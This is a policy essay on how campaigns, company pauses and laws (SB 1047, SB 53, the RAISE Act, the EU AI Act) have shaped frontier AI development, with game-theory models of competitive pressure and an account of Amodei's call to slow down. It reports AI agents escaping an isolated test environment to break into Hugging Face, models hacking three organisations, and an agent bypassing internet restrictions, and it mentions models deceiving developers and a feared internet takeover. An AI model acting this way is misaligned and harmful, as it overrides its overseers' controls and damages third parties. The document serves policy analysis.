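
### The boycott, the employees' letter and the pauses of 2026

In 2026 some consumers boycotted ChatGPT while critics were attacking OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Platformer's *What is OpenAI going to do when the truth comes out?* raised the question of how OpenAI could have won within days what Anthropic had failed to get. Altman presented those terms as part of the deal itself, so boycotters cannot take credit for them. The number of cancelled subscriptions would show how large the boycott was,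 but not whether it changed OpenAI's conduct.

The companies made their largest changes that year after accidents. In July OpenAI was testing how well an agent could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agent escaped from an environment that should have been isolated and spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agent only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, according to the letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states sent to Altman on 3 August.

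They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported problems, and stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran the tests safely. Unlike most campaigners, they could threaten to enforce state consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

By then, a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had also signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government for regulation. Washenko (2026) reported this on 28 July in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. These workers had better access to company leaders than any outside campaigner, yet they still turned to the government. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a similar title.

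OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped some training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had halted hacking tests run by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

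OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that within five days the company had announced it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they used tools. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

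The attorneys general deserve little credit for these pauses. They had demanded an end to one kind of test, but the pause OpenAI announced two weeks later covered training. Anthropic also slowed down, though their letter was addressed only to OpenAI. A developer that has just lost control of its own agent has strong reasons to stop and repair its safeguards even without outside pressure. Still, fear of investigation may have made the pauses longer or more public.

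### How much credit advocates can claim

Companies rarely say why they changed. Cognition's changelog gives a date but no reason. Google denied breaking its promises, so it could hardly say that criticism had made it keep them. OpenAI did explain its May 2025 decision, but it had an interest in appearing to listen to civic leaders rather than yield to law enforcement.

The right comparison is with what would have happened without the campaign. Suppose a startup like Cognition had a 40 percent chance of publishing a use policy that summer anyway, and the campaign raised the chance to 60 percent. These numbers are invented. If the company then publishes, the chance that the campaign made the difference is

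(60 − 40) / 60 = one third

This assumes that no company refuses to publish out of spite. The campaign's share of the credit depends heavily on the chance of publication without a campaign, which nobody can observe directly. If that chance was only 10 percent, the campaign deserves five sixths of the credit.

Comparison with other companies helps a little. OpenAI's 22-day delay with Deep Research suggests that Google might well have published its first card around mid-April regardless of press coverage. For Cognition, the best comparison would be with similar startups that nobody campaigned against, to see how many published a use policy over the same three months.

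Campaign groups also have good reason to publicise their wins and say less about their failed campaigns. Suppose a group targets ten companies and two change, but one would have changed anyway. Its supporters will hear about two successes, although the campaigns changed only one company in ten. A public register of demands, including those companies refused, would make failed campaigns harder to hide. Even Chicken Watch lists only the pledges companies made.

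The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's exit agreements. The terms that Vox exposed had been in place since 2019, and OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements within six days of the report. It would almost certainly not have done so that week without the story. The company also apologised for the terms, so it was clearly responding to the report.

However, Kwon told employees that OpenAI's team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, in a message that Hasnain quotes from Vox's follow-up report. If that is right, OpenAI might have eventually removed the clause even without the story. It's safer to say that the story determined when and how widely OpenAI acted, and probably whether it released people who had already left, since a company quietly correcting its paperwork would have had little reason to write to them.

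But this case is more an example of journalism than of campaigning. A reporter obtained the documents, the company's own staff objected, and no advocacy group had to threaten anything. The clearest case involving an advocacy group is Google's disclosure about its testers. Google had avoided the question since April and answered it when TIME was about to publish the parliamentarians' letter. The answer covered one model and came five months after that model's release.

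The OpenAI restructuring shows that pressure can change a much larger decision, but its lesson for company campaigns is limited because OpenAI could not safely ignore the attorneys general. Advocates supplied arguments and public attention to officials who already had power over the company. In most disputes about how a developer trains or releases models, no official has had comparable power, so campaigners have to put pressure on the company themselves.

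### What companies granted quickly

Companies gave way within weeks when the demand was for a one-time action. OpenAI sent its former employees a message, and Google published a model card describing tests it said it had already run. Neither step delayed a product, and both helped end bad coverage. This fits the earlier prediction that a race makes small, quick concessions easier to win.

Campaigns did worse when their demands would bind a company in future, even if those demands required little right away. Cognition did not publish the testing policy it was asked for, and Google did not offer a timetable for reports on later models. A company can easily announce a timetable, but keeping to it becomes difficult when a report isn't ready and a competitor has just released something better. The exception is OpenAI, whose nonprofit kept control under conditions that also apply to later decisions,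 but in that case the state could have gone to court.

None of these campaigns persuaded a developer to slow down. Campaigners had hardly tried, because they mostly chose modest demands they thought they could win. PauseAI UK wants a halt to frontier development, yet in its letter to Google it asked only for definitions, dates and names. The record therefore can't show how a developer would respond to a well-funded campaign to delay a particular model until outsiders had tested it.

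The pauses of 2026 are relevant to whether companies could meet such a demand. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic accepted several weeks of disruption at about the same time. Both judged that they could bear the delay, although executives often treat delay as impossible because of competition. However, their rivals were also in trouble then, and each company chose what to stop and when to start again.

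## How an AI safety bill becomes law, and how long it takes

A developer that pauses its own training decides when to start again. A law can take some of that control away, but a bill first has to get through a long series of votes and negotiations, and the companies it would regulate lobby during most of them. California's SB 1047 went through six committees in 2024, and its text changed ten times before the governor vetoed it.

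### SB 1047

By June 2024 the bill required developers to have a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits, and it banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several other provisions. A developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity and purpose of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the system.

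If a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to shut it down or delete it, and to award damages to the people harmed. Courts could have disregarded any corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid liability.

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, but opposition grew over the summer. Google and Meta joined trade associations in opposing it. Anthropic asked for changes, and later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, endorsed the bill.

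In August, Wiener made many concessions, which Nathan Calvin described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The June version had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. The new version required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, which a developer can meet even if something goes wrong. Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division, gave its main jobs to an existing agency, and dropped perjury charges for false statements to the state.

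The change to the penalties mattered more, because the attorney general could now seek a fine only for a violation that caused harm or created an imminent risk. A developer that never wrote a safety protocol would have faced no fine until its model caused harm or was about to.

Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with sensitive details removed, and the state would have had to write binding rules for auditors. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the final text also required annual audits from 2026, two years earlier than in the June version.

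The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the August amendments had weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9. The concessions may have won votes in the Assembly, but the number of senators voting no rose from one in May to nine.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover. It used their cost and the computing needed to train them, but he argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could make the public feel safer than it was. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and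 accepted that a state might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Wiener found these reasons contradictory. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the bill. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short.

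### SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) described the early version as largely a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and reported that some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or audit requirements.

After the veto, Newsom had asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its final report, in June 2025, favoured a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their claims. On 8 July Wiener expanded SB 53 to include much of this, and Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, announced the amendments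 the next day.

The resulting law has four main parts. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets its danger thresholds, uses outside testers and handles risks from models it uses only internally. If the company makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must also publish a report by the time they release each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of their models.

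Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees responsible for managing these risks for reporting serious dangers or violations to the authorities.

In SB 53, Wiener left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement, its checks on computing customers and its liability for harm. He told a legislative committee that the bill was a transparency bill, not a liability bill, according to a CalMatters transcript. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of 10 percent of a model's training cost, or at least $10 million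 for the smallest model it covered.

SB 53 is stricter in one respect than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The attorney general can fine a company for failing to publish its framework or for breaking it, even if nobody is harmed. SB 1047's final text did not penalize that conduct. The maximum fine is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

Amendments narrowed SB 53 again in its last weeks. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped audits that were due to start in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Outside testers and auditors are often contractors, so the people best placed to notice a false safety claim may have lost their protection.

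The same amendments narrowed the incidents that companies have to report. Loss of control over a model now counts only if it causes death or injury. Under that definition, OpenAI may not have had to report its agent's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, since nobody is known to have been hurt. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

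The last major amendments came on 5 September. The Assembly waived several of its procedural rules and passed the bill a week later by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8, according to the bill's history on Open States, a website that tracks state legislation. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't fully explain why he accepted SB 53, which still selects models by computing power and reserves the full duties for companies with high revenue. Before he signed, three trade groups pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build a powerful model, and that his own working group had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. He probably cared more about how much the law required of developers than about which models it covered. A crude threshold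 also does less harm when the main duty is to publish documents.

Within six weeks of the law's duties taking effect in January 2026, the advocacy group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The group said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Johnston thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because companies write their own plans, can change them as needed, and only have to follow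 them and be honest about them.

### New York, Illinois and California's later bills

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required safety frameworks and incident reports, but it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Companies would have had 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until December.

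Hochul then signed the bill on condition that the legislature rewrite it through a follow-up bill, which New York calls a chapter amendment. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations without enough detail. The legislature passed the amendment in March 2026. It replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

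New York kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and enforce the law. California has no equivalent, since its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions. The new office could make the law stricter without another vote, or do very little, depending on who runs it. The amendment also delayed the start of the law's duties to 1 January 2027. Alston & Bird gave the original effective date as 19 March 2026.

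Audit requirements are starting to return in other bills. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028, the year they would have begun under the June 2024 version of SB 1047. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California bills, both pending since early 2025. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 as a plan for a public register of AI auditors.

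### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its draft regulated AI systems by their use, placed the heaviest duties on uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and contained no rules for general-purpose models.

The Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected European Parliament also had to agree on the text. The Council added general-purpose systems to its version in December 2022, and Parliament added duties for the makers of the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reported that the French developer Mistral, through its ties to President Emmanuel Macron, had almost stopped the act from passing.

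Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept the binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

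Transformer also cited Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which found that two thirds of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament held in 2023 were with industry. The article's writer belongs to the AI safety community, and a meeting does not show that a legislator changed a vote. But the figure gives some idea of how many people were opposing the rules while legislators were adding them.

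The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024, and the Council gave final approval that May. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

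### How the intervals compare

The table shows the number of months from each bill's introduction or, for the EU, from the Commission's proposal. The EU figures cover only the rules for general-purpose models. Bans on a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, took effect earlier.

| Law | Final passage | First duties | First power to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (February 2024) | 7 | None: vetoed | None: vetoed |
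| SB 53 (January 2025) | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| SB 53, counted from SB 1047's introduction | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| RAISE Act (March 2025) | 3 for the first text, 12 for the final one | 22 | 22 |
| EU AI Act (April 2021) | 37 | 51 | 63 |

Every company case in the previous section was faster than these laws. In the slowest, Google took 142 days to name its outside testers. SB 53's duties took two and a half times as long to take effect, even on the most favourable count.

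How long a bill takes depends a good deal on the starting date, though. Wiener added the duty to publish a framework to SB 53 on 8 July 2025. Newsom signed the bill 83 days later, the same time Cognition took to publish its rules for customers, and the duty applied within six months of being added. Legislators moved that quickly because the governor's own experts had already settled most of the substance. In Europe, even counting from Parliament's vote in June 2023, the rules for general-purpose models took 26 months to apply and 38 to become enforceable.

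The slower route also produced different results. In its August 2025 letter, PauseAI UK had asked Google for a definition of deployment, a timetable for safety reports and the names of its testers. Google gave only some of the names, for one model. SB 53, which Newsom signed a month after the letter, covers most of the rest. Under the law, releasing a model to outsiders for use counts as deployment unless the release is mainly for development or evaluation. A safety report is due for every new frontier model by the day of its release. The law doesn't require companies to name their testers, so Google's answer went further on that point.

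In the year between SB 53's introduction and its first duties taking effect, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released at least eight leading models: GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. No state law required a safety report for any of them. The European process spanned even more releases. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-3 when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex months before the Commission could fine anyone over a general-purpose model.

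This lag matters most when the danger comes from a particular model about to be released. It matters less for duties that apply to every later model, because a law that comes too late for eight releases can still cover the next fifty if its definitions still fit them.

### Where a bill can die or shrink

Many bills never reach a governor. Transformer reported that the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, appeared to have led a successful campaign in 2024 to kill Connecticut's AI bill. In California, bills that cost the state money go to an appropriations committee, which sets many of them aside and then decides on them together. Both of Wiener's bills went through this process in each house. The Assembly's committee passed SB 1047 in August 2024 with the concessions that removed the Frontier Model Division.

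Amendments do much of their damage near the end of a session, when opponents know that sponsors have to choose between a weaker bill and waiting until the next year. SB 53's last major amendments were in print for about a week before the final vote, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. An advocacy group with one or two staff in the state capital will struggle to respond to a rewritten bill in a week, whereas a trade association can assign several lawyers to it.

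A governor can veto a bill outright, as Newsom did, or threaten a veto to get it rewritten, as Hochul did. Hochul's approach left the sponsors better off than a veto would have, because they kept a law and some of its stronger provisions, but they gave up nine tenths of the maximum fines. Both governors bargained after the legislature had voted, when sponsors had little left to trade. SB 53 avoided this because Wiener based the bill on a report that Newsom had commissioned. It also passed with more than two thirds of each house, so the legislature could in principle have overridden a veto.

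Delaying the effective date is the least visible way to weaken a bill. New York moved its date from March 2026 to January 2027, which gave developers more than nine extra months before the state's duties applied, at a time when they were releasing new models every few weeks. The EU's duties took effect a year before the EU could enforce them. A developer that ignored the rules during that year risked little beyond bad publicity, which was also the main risk in breaking a voluntary commitment.

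### Whether failed bills pay off

After the veto, Wiener said the fight over SB 1047 had been worthwhile because the debate had advanced AI safety internationally and forced the major developers to be specific about the protections they could offer. His cosponsors said much the same. Their claim is more credible than most made after a defeat, because there is a traceable connection between the failed bill and the later law.

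In 2025 testimony transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener told a committee how SB 1047 led to SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up a working group, the group wrote a report, and Wiener put parts of the report into SB 53. Without a bill to veto, Newsom would have had much less reason to commission the report that autumn. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also backed SB 53, which reused the 10^26-operation threshold, the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. The RAISE Act's original thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, were also the same as SB 1047's.

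The failed bill, SB 1047, may also have made its successor, SB 53, look moderate. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Without SB 1047, a company might have considered SB 53 extreme.

The parts of SB 1047 that returned in SB 53 were the ones developers minded least. Nothing in SB 53 lets the state stop a dangerous release or makes a developer pay for harm. If the aim of SB 1047 was to establish those powers, SB 53 did not achieve it. The sponsors might also have won a disclosure law in 2024 if they had asked for one, since most large developers already published safety frameworks, and it would have covered another year of models. But in 2024 Newsom had not yet heard from his experts, and developers had not yet seen a tougher bill to compare a disclosure law with.

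SB 1047 is weak evidence that failed bills generally help later efforts, because it is only one case and was unusually prominent. It passed both houses and drew in famous scientists and a governor with national ambitions. A bill that dies in committee doesn't require a response from the governor. SB 1047 helped after it failed because it had nearly become law and the veto message conceded that the problem was real. Sponsors can't count on either when they introduce a bill.

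## Whether competitors are bound too

A company that gives in to a campaign usually restrains only itself. If a developer agrees to hold back each new model for a month while outsiders test it, some customers who need the best coding model that month will buy a rival's, build their software around it and never come back. The rival, which conceded nothing, then has more users and more money for its next training run.

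Many people inside the companies see the problem this way. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that researchers fear if their companies stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that senior staff at several developers signed a statement in July 2026 saying competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down alone.

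### A two-company example

An example with invented numbers shows how large the problem can be. Two developers are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard, such as outside testing before release. Adopting it costs a company 10. Each adoption benefits both companies by 8, because an accident at either would scare off customers and bring investigators to the whole industry. A company that adopts alone also loses 30 in business to its rival.

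If neither company adopts a safeguard, each gets 0. If both adopt one, each loses 10 and benefits from both safeguards, which gives 8 + 8 − 10 = 6. If only one adopts, it gets 8 − 10 − 30 = −32, and its rival gets 8 + 30 = 38. The table shows what one company gets in each case.

| | Rival adopts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts | 6 | −32 |
| Company refuses | 38 | 0 |

Adopting lowers the company's payoff by 32 whatever its rival does, from 0 to −32 if the rival refuses and from 38 to 6 if the rival adopts. So without pressure neither company adopts, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

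A campaign or a fine must therefore threaten each company with a loss of more than 32. At 33, a company that refuses gets −33 if its rival refuses and 5 if its rival adopts. A company that adopts gets −32 and 6, so adopting is slightly better in both cases. Companies also have to believe the threat. If a regulator catches only half of violations, the fine has to exceed 64. If each unit were worth $1 million, even a fine of 32 would be 32 times the maximum SB 53 allows for one violation.

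A campaign against only one company can succeed and still leave the rival with 38 and no reason to follow. Campaigners would have to threaten both, and few groups have the resources for two long campaigns at once. Under a law, both companies face the same penalty. If the threat works, neither pays the fine and each gets 6, more than it had before the law. An executive can therefore sincerely ask the government to require something he would refuse to do alone.

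Lost business accounts for 30 of the 32, and the safeguard itself costs its adopter only 2 more than it brings in. For a safeguard that loses a company no business to competitors, such as protecting employees who report dangers, a threat of just over 2 would be enough. Campaigners can hope to win such demands one company at a time.

The example counts only what the companies gain and lose. The public might gain far more than 8 from a safeguard against a catastrophe, or lose from one that delays a useful product, but neither effect changes what the companies choose.

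### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to adopt a restraint if competitors adopt it too. If both companies in the example make this promise, both adopt the safeguard and each gets 6. If only one makes it, neither adopts the safeguard and each stays at 0. The promise can't leave a company worse off, so joint adoption is worth choosing even without a campaign or fine.

This holds only if each company can check what the other is doing. A company that secretly breaks the agreement gets 38, and the honest one gets −32. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly the honest company finds out. Suppose the amounts in the example are monthly, and both companies drop the safeguard for good once either catches the other cheating. The cheater gains an extra 32 for every month it stays hidden, then loses the 6 a month it would have got by cooperating. That loss takes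 a little over five months to cancel the gain from one hidden month, and 16 months to cancel the gain from three. A company that expects the next model to decide the race will care little about cooperation 16 months from now.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but outsiders can't see when it starts a training run or which models its researchers use. Verifying a pledge to slow down therefore requires inspectors.

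The wording of the condition matters when more than two companies are involved. If the pledge takes effect only when every rival joins, a single refusal releases everyone. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called Anthropic's slowdown pledge "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A pledge that depends only on a company's two or three closest rivals is more likely to take effect, but then the other companies can win business from those that signed. Campaigners who ask for a conditional pledge should at least get the company to name the rivals, the date and what would count as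 adoption.

### Which developers are covered

The table shows which of nine developers of large general-purpose models are covered by three sets of promises and two laws. The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for such models. Its column uses the European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025. Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so some entries for the two laws are estimates.

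| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code of practice | SB 53, full duties | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
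| Mistral (France) | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, probably with systemic-risk duties |
| Zhipu (China) | No | Yes | No | Unlikely | At least the basic duties |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | Unlikely | At least the basic duties |
| Alibaba (China) | No | No | No | Unclear | At least the basic duties |

Of the promises, the one made in Seoul covered the most companies, seven of the nine, including one Chinese company. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Neither choice exempts the company from the AI Act, which applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

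SB 53 and the EU rules set very different thresholds. SB 53 counts any later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations and affiliates' revenue toward its threshold of $500 million. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue one still has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models. The European Commission treats about 10^23 operations as the sign of a general-purpose model and presumes systemic risk at 10^25. The EU has no revenue threshold, and the Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

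The newsletter writer lockestep1776 points out in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that a developer covered by both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act has to meet New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which makes California's largely irrelevant. A strict state can therefore change what a company does everywhere, as long as the company wants to do business in that state.

Chinese developers fall under the EU's rules when they offer models in Europe, but regulators can do little to enforce those rules against a company that has no staff or assets there. Neither law applies to a model that a company trains and sells only in China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that the best Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind the American ones. If he's right, a long American slowdown would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up, but a delay of a few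 weeks would not.

Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it. The EU excuses open-source models from most documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A duty to test before release can work for these developers as it does for others, but a duty to monitor customers or withdraw a dangerous model can't, because users keep their copies and can remove the safeguards. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column hostile to the large closed developers, estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If closed developers slowed down together for longer than that, they might only let the open models catch up.

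### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he said two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

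He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check whether it followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

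The evaluators are meant to catch hidden cheating. Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman agreed the same day and wrote that OpenAI "will do the same", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support.

So one company's promise led its closest rival to follow within hours, without a law or a campaign against OpenAI. Amodei later described this kind of influence as a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The goodwill replaces some of the business that the adopter loses, and letting in evaluators loses little business.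 It would take far more goodwill to make up for a long delay to a new model. Amodei also admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else.

Amodei thinks regulation works best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The US and Chinese governments, whose support he most needed, were not keen. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Trump refused to slow down, and that China's state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

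### Antitrust limits on agreements

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output, and that a safety justification would then probably fail as a defense. An agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would look very different to a court.

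This complicates conditional pledges. The agreement that gets both companies from 0 to 6 works by preventing either from releasing faster to win the other's customers, and antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition. A company that slows down alone, or asks for a law, runs much less antitrust risk.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Officials from both parties were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division,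 said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

The officials had in mind a 2014 precedent, when the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. AI developers could probably share descriptions of attacks, flaws in their models and reports of incidents on the same basis. The precedent doesn't settle whether they may discuss release dates or how much to spend on training, which a slowdown would have to cover.

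Companies also have little official guidance. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter AI Central, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needs special legal protection.

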